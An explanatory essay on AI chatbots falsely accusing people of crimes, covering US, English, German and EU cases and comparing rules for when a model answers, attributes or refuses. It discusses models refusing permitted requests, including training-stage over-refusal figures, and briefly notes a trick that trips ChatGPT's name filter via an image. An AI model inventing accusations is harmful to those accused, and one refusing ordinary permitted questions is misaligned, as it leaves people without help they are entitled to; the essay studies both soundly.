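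The finding about the reasonable reader protects OpenAI less than it might seem. A landlord who asks about an applicant has no inside knowledge and nothing to compare the answer with, so a court could reach the opposite conclusion about him. OpenAI could still point to its warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Volokh has argued that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. He quotes OpenAI's own warning, published with GPT-4 in 2023, that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users come to trust the models. The landlord also cannot tell from a general notice which sentence to doubt.

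The fault rules are a more lasting obstacle. An editor reads an accusation before it goes to print, so a court can ask what she knew, but no employee of OpenAI read the answer about Walters before Riehl did. If a developer is only at fault when somebody there knew or should have known about a particular falsehood, a public figure will almost always have to find the allegation and report it before the developer becomes liable. He therefore has little chance of winning damages for the first false answer. The same may often be true of a private person, who has to prove only negligence but needs an expert to say what a careful developer would have done.

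### Starbuck v. Google and the value of a warning

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he did warn the developer. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and, under Delaware's rules, asks only whether the suit could possibly succeed. The ruling is therefore not a finding that Google defamed him.

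Starbuck says he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He complained on X again that month, and in July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department.

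The suit concerns 22 outputs that Google's AI produced after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations that Starbuck had committed sexual assault, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and shot a man in the leg. He says the AI invented all of it, including the sources, and Google does not contend that any of it is true. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, Google told reporters that most of the claims related to Bard and that it had dealt with them in 2023. That does not fit the complaint, which dates the 22 outputs to 2025. Google also said that a creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. This may turn out to matter, because the ruling does not identify the prompts that produced the outputs.

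Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received these statements. His evidence included two unnamed people who had approached him. One asked about assault allegations, and the other believed that Starbuck had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He also relied on the AI's own output, which put the number of users who had received its false statements about him at 2,843,917.

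Google replied that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe it on this point. Adams held that she could not assume, against the plaintiff, that the AI's statements were always false, and that on this record it might have tracked its users and counted correctly. She took the same approach to the AI's supposed admission that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage political opponents. She would not disregard this theory, "sensational as that theory may be", before the parties had exchanged evidence (Claims Journal, 2026).

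Both statements are nearly worthless as evidence. A chatbot does not normally see how many other people have received a given answer, and it would probably produce a figure like 2,843,917 for anyone who pressed it. It would be about as likely to do so if nobody else had received the answer as if many people had. If it made up its claims about Starbuck's criminal record, it probably made up its claims about its own record-keeping too. Adams did not find otherwise, and she noted that Starbuck may have trouble proving later that other people received the outputs.

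The ruling could still give Starbuck records more useful than the number, because the case now moves to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Google may have logs showing who received answers about him, and it will have internal messages about his complaints. In the United States, a person who is not suing cannot demand such records, so a lawsuit may be the only way to learn how widely an allegation has spread. Starbuck had to go through nine months of argument to reach discovery.

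His letters matter most to the question of actual malice. Soon after he sued, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) dismissed the chatbot's admissions but said that his claim might succeed if Google's staff knew about specific false statements and the company kept publishing them. Adams distinguished *Walters* partly on this ground, since Walters had no comparable evidence that OpenAI knew. It is still unclear what the letters said. They predate all 22 outputs, so they could have warned Google about those falsehoods only if the AI had already been producing them. If Starbuck reported one invented assault and the AI then invented a shooting, Google could argue that it had no notice of the shooting, and it could argue the same about each new accusation the AI generated.

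Adams also declined to give effect to Google's disclaimers, because nothing before her showed what they said or who had seen them. She did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had conceded the point for this motion only. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over statements by its AI. Meta settled in August 2025, so that case produced no ruling to guide other courts.

### Keene v. Google

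The television series *Black Bird* tells the story of James Keene, who went from prison to working for the FBI. According to his complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Google's AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence without parole, and later that he had murdered three women. One Overview cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the article contained no such statement.

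The details resemble those of another man in the story, a convicted kidnapper. Keene was sent into a prison to befriend him and inform on him. If the model took the details from this man, it reversed Keene's role, as Copilot did with the court reporter Martin Bernklau. Being well known did not protect Keene, whose name appears close to the words "serial killer" on hundreds of pages about the series.

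Keene complained to Google within days. He says the company privately apologised and called the statements an unknown error by its AI. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be this case, Google argued to a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the claim proceed. He treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a factual dispute that he could not settle at that stage. Like Walters, Keene counts as a public figure for these purposes and must prove actual malice.

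On 14 October he filed an amended complaint. Google had not responded to it when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day. It lists new Overviews from June to September 2026, after more than a year of complaints. One repeated the claim of a life sentence. Milder ones called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

The milder statements may be harder to fight. Keene did go to prison in a drug case. He disputes that he sold guns, that he was charged with a weapons offence and that he was a "kingpin", a word with no exact meaning. Anyone who hears this correction is reminded of his drug conviction. A jury may also think that wrongly calling a drug dealer a kingpin does little further harm to his reputation, but nobody would think that about wrongly accusing him of three murders.

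### The Munich injunction

A German court has gone further than any of these American ones. In 2026 the Regional Court Munich I ordered Google to stop making false claims in AI Overviews about two local publishers, which *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* names as Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When users searched for either name with the word "scam", the Overview read, "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices", and described subscription traps and poor customer service. The court found that the model had confused the publishers with other companies under suspicion.

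Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the search (UTS, 2026). A user who only wanted the publisher's website could therefore see fraud suggested in the search box and then confirmed in the answer.

Search engines have usually been able to argue that they only point to what others have written. The court rejected this defence for AI Overviews, holding that they contain independent, new and substantive statements, some of which appeared in none of the linked pages. No website had libelled the publishers, so they had none to sue, and only Google could change the output. Belanger (2026) points out in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet* that the reasoning could apply to any AI search engine or chatbot that misstates its sources.

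Security Management reports that the court also held that the statements have no free speech protection of their own, because an algorithm produced them. Before going to court, the publishers sent Google a letter demanding that it stop, and Google did not act on it. So even in this case, the people accused had to find the error and report it first. But they did not have to prove what anyone at Google knew, because a German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault.

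This was a preliminary ruling in an urgent procedure. Google has said it will appeal, and another court may disagree. The ruling bars Google from repeating the claims but doesn't compensate the publishers for lost customers. Such an order may be what a private person wants most, but it doesn't stop other companies' chatbots from repeating the claim.

### Who has to prove what

In most of these cases, nobody seriously argued that the allegations were true. The parties disputed who had read them, what the developer knew and what harm followed. When a model has invented a crime, its developer has no evidence that the crime happened and little reason to claim that it did.

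An allegation is hard to prove or disprove when it has some basis, such as a patient's angry review of a dentist, or when it concerns something that left no record. The outcome may then depend on which side has the burden of proof.

| Legal rule | Who must prove truth or falsity | What else the accused person must show |
|---|---|---|
| US libel law, on matters of public concern | The accused person, that it is false | Fault by the publisher, and often actual damage |
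| English libel law | The publisher, that it is substantially true | Serious harm to his reputation |
| GDPR duty of accuracy | The company, that it has met the duty | That the data are about him |
| EU removal from search results | The accused person, that it is manifestly inaccurate | That the result appears in a search for his name |

The US rule comes from *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a case about newspaper articles that linked a businessman to organised crime. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a private plaintiff suing a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove that the statement was false. The majority accepted that some people with a just claim would lose, because evidence cannot always settle what happened. It preferred this to deterring newspapers from printing true reports they might be unable to prove.

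Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on behalf of those people, pointing out that lost records, fading memories or a lack of eyewitnesses can make it impossible for an honourable person to disprove gossip about his past. He described this problem of disproof cost almost forty years before anyone sued over a chatbot.

How *Hepps* applies to a chatbot is uncertain. The court left open what happens when the defendant is not part of the media, and its rule covers only matters of public concern. Crime usually qualifies, but a private answer to a landlord about an unknown man's marriage may not. If *Hepps* does not apply, the burden would depend on state law, and some states could require the developer to prove that the allegation was true.

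The majority's argument is also weaker when applied to a chatbot. The rule protects a reporter who has a source she trusts but cannot produce in court. A model that invents an accusation has no such source, and putting the burden of proof on its developer would deter few true reports. The argument is stronger when a model accurately summarises a newspaper investigation, since a developer worried about proving every claim might suppress the summary.

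English courts, by contrast, presume that a defamatory statement is false, and under the Defamation Act 2013 a publisher who relies on truth as a defence must prove that the statement is substantially true. Suppose a chatbot tells an English landlord that an applicant struck his wife one evening in 2014. To use that defence, the developer would have to prove that the applicant did so, which it almost certainly could not do.

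He might still lose, because the Act also requires him to show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation. One landlord's opinion of him may not be enough, and he may not know that the landlord read the statement. He also has only a year from publication to sue, unless a court extends the time, and a year can easily pass before he hears about an answer in someone else's private chat.

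The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. The actor Johnny Depp brought two cases about whether he had abused his wife. In London in 2020, the publisher of the Sun had to prove that he had, and the judge found that it had done so for 12 of 14 alleged incidents. In Virginia in 2022, Depp had to prove that his former wife's statements were false, and a jury mostly found for him. In both cases the side with the burden of proof won, after the court had heard weeks of testimony and seen messages, photographs and recordings. A private couple in 2014 might have left no evidence except their memories, and then the burden of proof could decide the case by itself.

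### Accuracy under European data protection law

The GDPR requires a company that holds personal data to keep them accurate and to demonstrate that it complies. A person who disputes the accuracy of the data can ask the company to stop using them while it checks. In theory, these rules suit disputes about unrecorded private conduct better than libel law does. The developer would have to justify holding a claim that it cannot verify, and the man accused over that evening in 2014 would not have to show who read the answer, what harm it did or what anyone at the company knew.

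The rules protect only living people, so Wolf River and the Munich publishers could not have used them, though Wolf River's four officers could have if they had lived in Europe. In practice, a person depends on a regulator or court to enforce the rules, which can take years, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen has found.

The EU's highest court has considered how much someone must prove before a search engine removes a result. In case C-460/20, decided in December 2022, a couple in the German financial industry asked Google to stop showing articles that criticised their companies' investment model, along with small photographs of the couple with luxury cars and aircraft. They said the articles contained false claims, and pointed to reports that the website that ran them published negative stories to extort money from its targets. Google refused, saying it could not tell whether the articles were accurate.

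The court put the burden of proof on the couple. Someone who wants a search result removed must show that the information, or at least a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They only have to provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need to win a lawsuit against the website first. If the evidence is good enough, the search engine must remove the link. If the evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine can refuse until a court decides, and it has no duty to investigate. When it learns that court proceedings about the page's accuracy are under way, it must warn users that the accuracy is in dispute.

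It made sense to ask this of the couple because Google had not written the articles, and removing a link affects a publisher and readers who are not part of the dispute. There is much less reason to apply the same standard to an AI Overview if, as the Munich court held, the overview is Google's own statement. Removing an accusation that a chatbot invented does not suppress another person's speech. No EU court has settled which standard applies to a model's answers, and developers have an obvious interest in being held to the one for search engines.

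The case then went back to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled in May 2023. It ordered Google to remove the small photographs because they meant little without the articles. The articles stayed in the results, in part because the couple had not given Google evidence that they were manifestly wrong. The couple were business people and had accounts and contracts to draw on. Under the same standard, a man accused of striking his wife at home might have only his own denial to send Google, and perhaps hers.

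## Rules for when a model should answer, attribute or refuse

Courts and regulators deal with an allegation after a model has made it and someone has found out. A developer can act earlier, through the rules it trains a model to follow and the filters it puts between the model and the user. Developers and scholars have tried or proposed at least five rules:

- State an allegation only if it is very probably true.
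- Say nothing about misconduct by a private person unless a search has found a source.
- Report an allegation only with its source and its status, such as alleged, charged, convicted or cleared.
- Block every answer that contains a certain person's name.
- Block a specific false claim after someone has reported it.

Any of these rules can lead a model to repeat a false allegation or withhold a true one. They differ in whether the accuser or the accused has to produce evidence.

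### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its privacy rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the models can override it. A model must refuse to give out people's private or sensitive details, even when those details are already on the web. The examples are mostly contact details. A model should give out a mayor's office number, for instance, but not her personal mobile number. What counts as private depends partly on context, so it is unclear whether a coach's conviction for abusing a child would count. If it did, a model would have to refuse even a parent with a good reason for asking, because OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for sensitive content.

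OpenAI treats false accusations separately, as a kind of mistake. It lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person alongside wrong medication doses, and says models can reduce the harm by avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions such as "Why did the club fire him for abuse?", which assumes he was fired for abuse.

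Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Under it, Claude should be calibrated and should weigh privacy among other values. Anthropic's separate *Usage Policy*, which binds users rather than the model, prohibits them from spreading misleading information about a person or compiling a dossier to harass someone, but allows for journalism. For uses that can affect someone's access to housing, it requires a qualified person to remain accountable and the affected person to know that AI was involved. A rejected tenant who knew this could ask what the chatbot had said about him, but a landlord who types a name into a chatbot has probably not read the policy.

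Both companies tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI forbids "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing as an example. If a user says that a stranger is loitering outside her home, the model should advise her to call the emergency services and should not contact the police itself. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing" for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious.

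Written rules help only if models can apply them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models a conversation and a policy with about 20 rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies using invented concepts. The measure is strict, since a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. Still, a sensible rule about accusations needs exceptions for public figures, convictions and people in danger, and exceptions made the task harder.

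### A high threshold

Under the first rule, a model states an allegation as fact only when the probability that it is true is above an assertion threshold, such as 95% for a private person. This works well for a crime that national newspapers covered, because the model can state the conviction without hedges that would make it sound doubtful. A developer can set a different threshold when the stakes differ.

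The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which nobody can check for most private people. Leading models also abstained too rarely when Kalai and colleagues told them the threshold.

A threshold for allegations also does not prevent false reassurance. After a search found nothing, the private person in the earlier example was 95.5% likely to have done nothing wrong. A model that applied its 95% threshold to denials too would tell a parent that a coach with the same odds was innocent. It would be wrong about 45 such coaches in every 1,000, which would put children at risk. Denials therefore need their own threshold, which should be much higher when someone's safety depends on the answer.

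### No source, no allegation

The second rule would have prevented the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because no search would have found a source for it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) distinguishes "quotes only" models from models that retrieve documents and use them to write an answer. A model that only quotes cannot invent an accusation, although it can quote a page about the wrong person. If the model writes its own summary, it can still add claims, as Google's AI Overviews did in the Munich case. The rule must therefore require that the retrieved page supports the allegation.

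Wikipedia has long had a similar rule. In 2005 an anonymous prankster wrote in its article on the American journalist John Seigenthaler that people had once suspected him of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed up for more than four months. Wikipedia's editors then wrote a policy on living people, under which anyone should immediately remove a contentious claim that has no source or a poor one. Whoever wants to restore the claim has to supply the evidence, so the person in the article doesn't have to prove anything.

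The policy is stricter for people whom no court has convicted. If someone is not a public figure, editors must "seriously consider not including" material suggesting that they committed or were accused of a crime. For public figures, editors may include an allegation that several reliable sources have documented, and should add any denial.

An encyclopedia can safely leave out a great deal, because few parents would look up a local swimming coach on Wikipedia or expect to find him there. But people ask chatbots about him directly, and an omission may affect what they do next. A chatbot also has no community of editors to argue about whether a source is good enough. If one patient's angry review counts as a source, the second rule does not protect the accused dentist.

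### Naming the source and the status

The third rule allows a model to report unproven allegations. In September 2016 the Indianapolis Star reported that two former gymnasts had accused Larry Nassar, a former doctor for the US gymnastics team, of sexual abuse. He denied it, and no court had convicted him. A model following this rule could have told a parent all of this more than a year before he pleaded guilty to sexual assault. A rule requiring a conviction would have made the model withhold the accusation during that time.

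But an official status can be wrong. Michigan State University, where Nassar worked, had investigated a complaint against him in 2014 and cleared him. If that finding had been public, reporting it without details would have been accurate but dangerously misleading. Errors can also hurt innocent people, because newspapers often give more coverage to an arrest than to the dropping of charges. A model should therefore date the status and include what is unknown, as in "The police charged him in March 2019, and I found no report of the outcome."

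Attribution also leaves the accusation in the reader's mind, where even an unsupported claim or a question in a headline can damage a reputation.

German courts let newspapers report a suspicion only if they have a minimum of evidence and the matter is of public interest. The newspaper must not present the person as guilty and normally has to ask them for comment first. These conditions put much of the burden on the publisher. A chatbot can meet some of them, but it cannot easily ask a coach for comment before answering a parent's question about him, and doing so would reveal to the coach that someone was asking.

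Some countries also give people a right of reply after publication. In France and Germany, a newspaper generally has to print a reply from someone it has written about, and in Germany that person does not have to prove the reply is true. This makes answering much easier and reaches roughly the same readers, though it doesn't shift the burden of proof to the accuser. The US Supreme Court rejected a Florida law of this kind in 1974, holding that the state may not force editors to print something.

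A developer could let people file a short reply for its chatbot to include whenever it repeats an allegation about them. The dentist could then give his side of the dispute with his patient. But the reply would not reach people who had already received the allegation unless the developer had kept a record of who they were and contacted them.

### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names. One was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes ChatGPT's false statement that Hood had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had helped to expose the bribery.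 OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and soon removed that block. The other names suggest that OpenAI had added filters after complaints.

A block on a name stops every accusation against that person, including new ones, without the person having to disprove any of them. This would appeal to someone like Robby Starbuck, who says Google's AI kept falsely accusing him of new crimes.

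Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it. One David Mayer, a theatre historian, had already suffered for years because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias. Because ChatGPT could not write Turley's name, it could not summarise his legal articles for a student or tell a user that the harassment story about him was false. Turley complained that the chatbot had first defamed him and then deleted him. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that someone could interrupt ChatGPT by hiding a blocked name in barely legible type within an image.

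Blocking names on request would most help people with something to hide. A man with three fraud convictions has more reason to ask than a man whom ChatGPT once falsely accused of theft. If the developer required evidence that a claim was false, the innocent man would still have to disprove the accusation. If it blocked names only for people who threatened to sue, few private people would benefit.

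### Blocking a claim after notice

The law professor Eugene Volokh makes a narrower proposal in his article "Large Libel Models?". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the details. An accused person tells the company that its model has attributed false quotations to a newspaper, or has described a prosecution that never happened. Someone at the company checks this with a search and adds the false claim to a table. A separate program then compares the model's answers with the table and removes any match before the user sees it, so the company does not have to retrain the model.

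Volokh accepts that the program would miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences. He thinks the law should require only reasonable steps. Few users would try to get round the filter, because most people who look someone up want accurate information. He compares the company to a reporter who learns that a story may be wrong and cannot simply publish it anyway.

Volokh's proposal makes an allegation much easier to disprove when the model has invented its source. Suppose a chatbot cites a nonexistent newspaper article reporting that a man struck his wife one evening in 2014. The man cannot prove what happened that evening, but under the proposal he only has to point out that the article does not exist. If the allegation comes from a credible source and the accused person disputes it, Volokh is inclined not to make the company investigate, so the proposal may not help someone falsely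 accused by a real person.

It also doesn't prevent the first false answer, or later ones until someone tells the accused person. The table would itself be a risk, because anyone who stole it would have a list of terrible accusations against thousands of named people.

A similar proposal, the James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* (2025), would require more from the accused. They would have to give notice of the exact prompt and output, and prove both concrete harm and the company's failure to act within a reasonable time. Cases in which the user suggested the accusation would be excluded. These conditions would protect developers from staged complaints, but a man whose neighbour tells him "ChatGPT says you hit your wife" does not have the prompt, and a man who was turned down for a flat may have no evidence of the reason. Dickinson doubts that any new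 legislation is necessary, arguing that long-standing general law can deal with defamation by AI.

American credit reporting law does more for the accused person than any of these proposals. When someone disputes an item in his file, the reporting agency must investigate for free, usually within 30 days. It must correct or delete the item if it is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the agency cannot verify it, so the burden of proof is on those who want to keep it. He can also see who has requested his file and have the agency notify recent recipients of the deletion.

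Companies that screen tenants come under the same law. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of such a company's report must tell the applicant so and name the company. A landlord who asks a chatbot may get the same kind of information, but it is doubtful that the applicant has the same rights.

The law works imperfectly. A 2013 study by the US Federal Trade Commission found errors in the credit reports of about one in five consumers. Agencies have often "verified" a disputed debt by asking the lender whether its own records match, which does not help if those records are wrong. Applying the rule to allegations of abuse raises a more basic difficulty, because a real debt usually leaves a contract or a payment record, but a real assault may leave nothing an agency could verify. Deleting every unverified allegation could have removed the gymnasts' accusations against Nassar in 2016.

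### One question under all five rules

Suppose a mother gives a chatbot a man's name and asks, "Has my daughter's new coach ever been accused of abuse?" In one case, a search finds nothing. In the other, it finds a 2019 newspaper report that a court convicted a different man with the same name. The table shows what the chatbot might say under each rule.

| Rule | The search finds nothing | The search finds the namesake's conviction |
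|---|---|---|
| High threshold | "I don't know whether anyone has accused him." | The same, if the model recognises that the match is weak. If not: "Yes. He abused a child." |
| Source required | "I found no source, so I can't say anything about this." | "Yes. A court convicted him of abusing a child in 2019." |
| Source and status | "I found no report of an accusation, charge or conviction. Many accusations never become public, so this tells you little." | "A newspaper reported in 2019 that a court convicted a man with this name of abusing a child. I can't tell whether he is the coach." |
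| Name blocked | "I'm unable to produce a response." | "I'm unable to produce a response." |
| Claim blocked after notice | Whatever the model would say without the rule, possibly including an invented accusation. | "Yes. A court convicted him of abusing a child in 2019." After the coach complains, the filter removes this sentence. |

The source requirement leads to a false answer in the second case because the model did find a source. Blocking the coach's name protects him from this error, but the mother may wonder why the chatbot will not discuss him. Wording that gives the source and status is accurate in both cases. The coach could still lose his job if she forwards it to other parents, some of whom will not read the last sentence carefully.

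A model should therefore check who the report is about before mentioning it. Suppose 50 men in the country have the coach's name, and the convicted man is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that he is the coach is then 2%, and telling the mother about the conviction would probably do more harm than good. If the report gives an age and county that fit the coach but would fit only one in a hundred of the other men, the chance rises to 67%. That is too low to justify accusing the coach, but high enough that the model should tell her about the report and suggest how to find out more. A matching date of birth would raise the chance above 99%.

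In England and Wales, a parent can also ask the police whether someone in contact with her child has a record of child sexual offences, and the police can tell her in confidence if they think the child is at risk. In the United States, the Center for SafeSport publishes a list of people it has disciplined in Olympic and Paralympic sport. A parent can also ask the club what checks it made. For the facts they cover, these sources are more complete than a web search, and a chatbot can recommend them without accusing anyone. It could do so under any of the first three rules, whether or not its search found something.

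### What refusal costs

Refusals also harm people. The lack of records that prevents an innocent man from clearing himself also prevents a woman from proving that her husband hit her. Tuerkheimer argues that real victims already face unwarranted disbelief. If chatbots mention an abuser only after a conviction, they add to the advantage he already has from acting in private.

Suppose parents ask about 1,000 coaches, ten of whom have abused a child. Public records exist for three of those ten. For 20 of the innocent coaches, a search turns up a guilty person with the same name. If a model reports everything it finds, three families get a correct warning and 20 get a false one. If it refuses every question, it avoids the 20 false warnings, but the three families get no warning. Checking dates of birth, where the records give them, could keep the three correct warnings and prevent nearly all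 the false ones. No rule about answering can identify the other seven abusers, because the model has no information about them.

Journalists also need access to unproven allegations, because their work includes finding out which are true. A reporter who asks for every published complaint against a children's home wants a list to check, and if the model refuses, she has to compile it by hand.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers a broader version of this argument, that even an unreliable answer about a person is a useful starting point for research. Volokh finds it forceful but doubts that people would do the research. A patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice will usually just choose another doctor. The argument is stronger for a reporter, who intends to check, than for a landlord with plenty of other applicants, but a model often cannot tell which of them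 is asking.

Models can also become too quick to refuse requests that have nothing to do with accusations. Xu and colleagues measured how often their two Apertus 1.5 models refused prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusal, after each stage of later training. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

| Training stage completed | Smaller model | Larger model |
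|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| Training on preferred answers | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Training on the Apertus charter | 81.5% | Stage not used |

Models should refuse some of these prompts, so the figures are not error rates, and only the trend is meaningful. Most of the increase came when the developers trained the models to favour the better of two answers. The test covers many subjects, so it does not show how often the models wrongly refuse questions about people. But in the defamation test, the same models refused most requests for biographies of private people. A developer who looked only at the defamation test could mistake general caution for a well-designed rule, and might not notice if the model also refused to tell a parent how to report a coach.

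### Helping someone write down what happened

When a woman says that her coach assaulted her and wants help with a statement to the police, the model does not have to decide whether he did it, because the claim is hers and she was there. It can help her put events in order, separate what she saw from what others told her, and list messages or witnesses that might support her account. An evidence threshold for the model's own allegations should not apply here, because the model would then refuse to help nearly everyone whose only evidence was their own memory.

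OpenAI's rules allow a model to translate, summarise or correct sensitive text that a user supplies, but not to add sensitive material of its own. The same limit makes sense when a user asks for help writing an accusation. If she writes "He grabbed my arm", the model can correct the spelling, but it should not change this to "He attacked me in a rage". An invented detail could also harm her, because a defence lawyer would ask about it in court.

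Someone with a grudge can ask for the same help, and the model may have no way to tell. But the effort of writing was never the main deterrent to false accusations. A liar who signs a statement still risks prosecution or a lawsuit, which is partly why a human's accusation deserves more weight than a chatbot's. The danger is greater when the user can avoid that risk. A model should refuse when one person asks for 40 reviews in different voices, each accusing the same dentist of fraud, because the reviews would present one person's claim as the accounts of 40 patients. Anthropic prohibits fake reviews for all users.

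The audience for an accusation also matters. Volokh notes that the law gives people some protection when they report a suspicion to the police, because the police are supposed to investigate before acting. Readers of a post in a neighbourhood group have no such duty. A model can help the woman write either a police report or a post, but before she posts, it should tell her that a public accusation could lead to a defamation suit and that she can report the assault to the police without posting anything.
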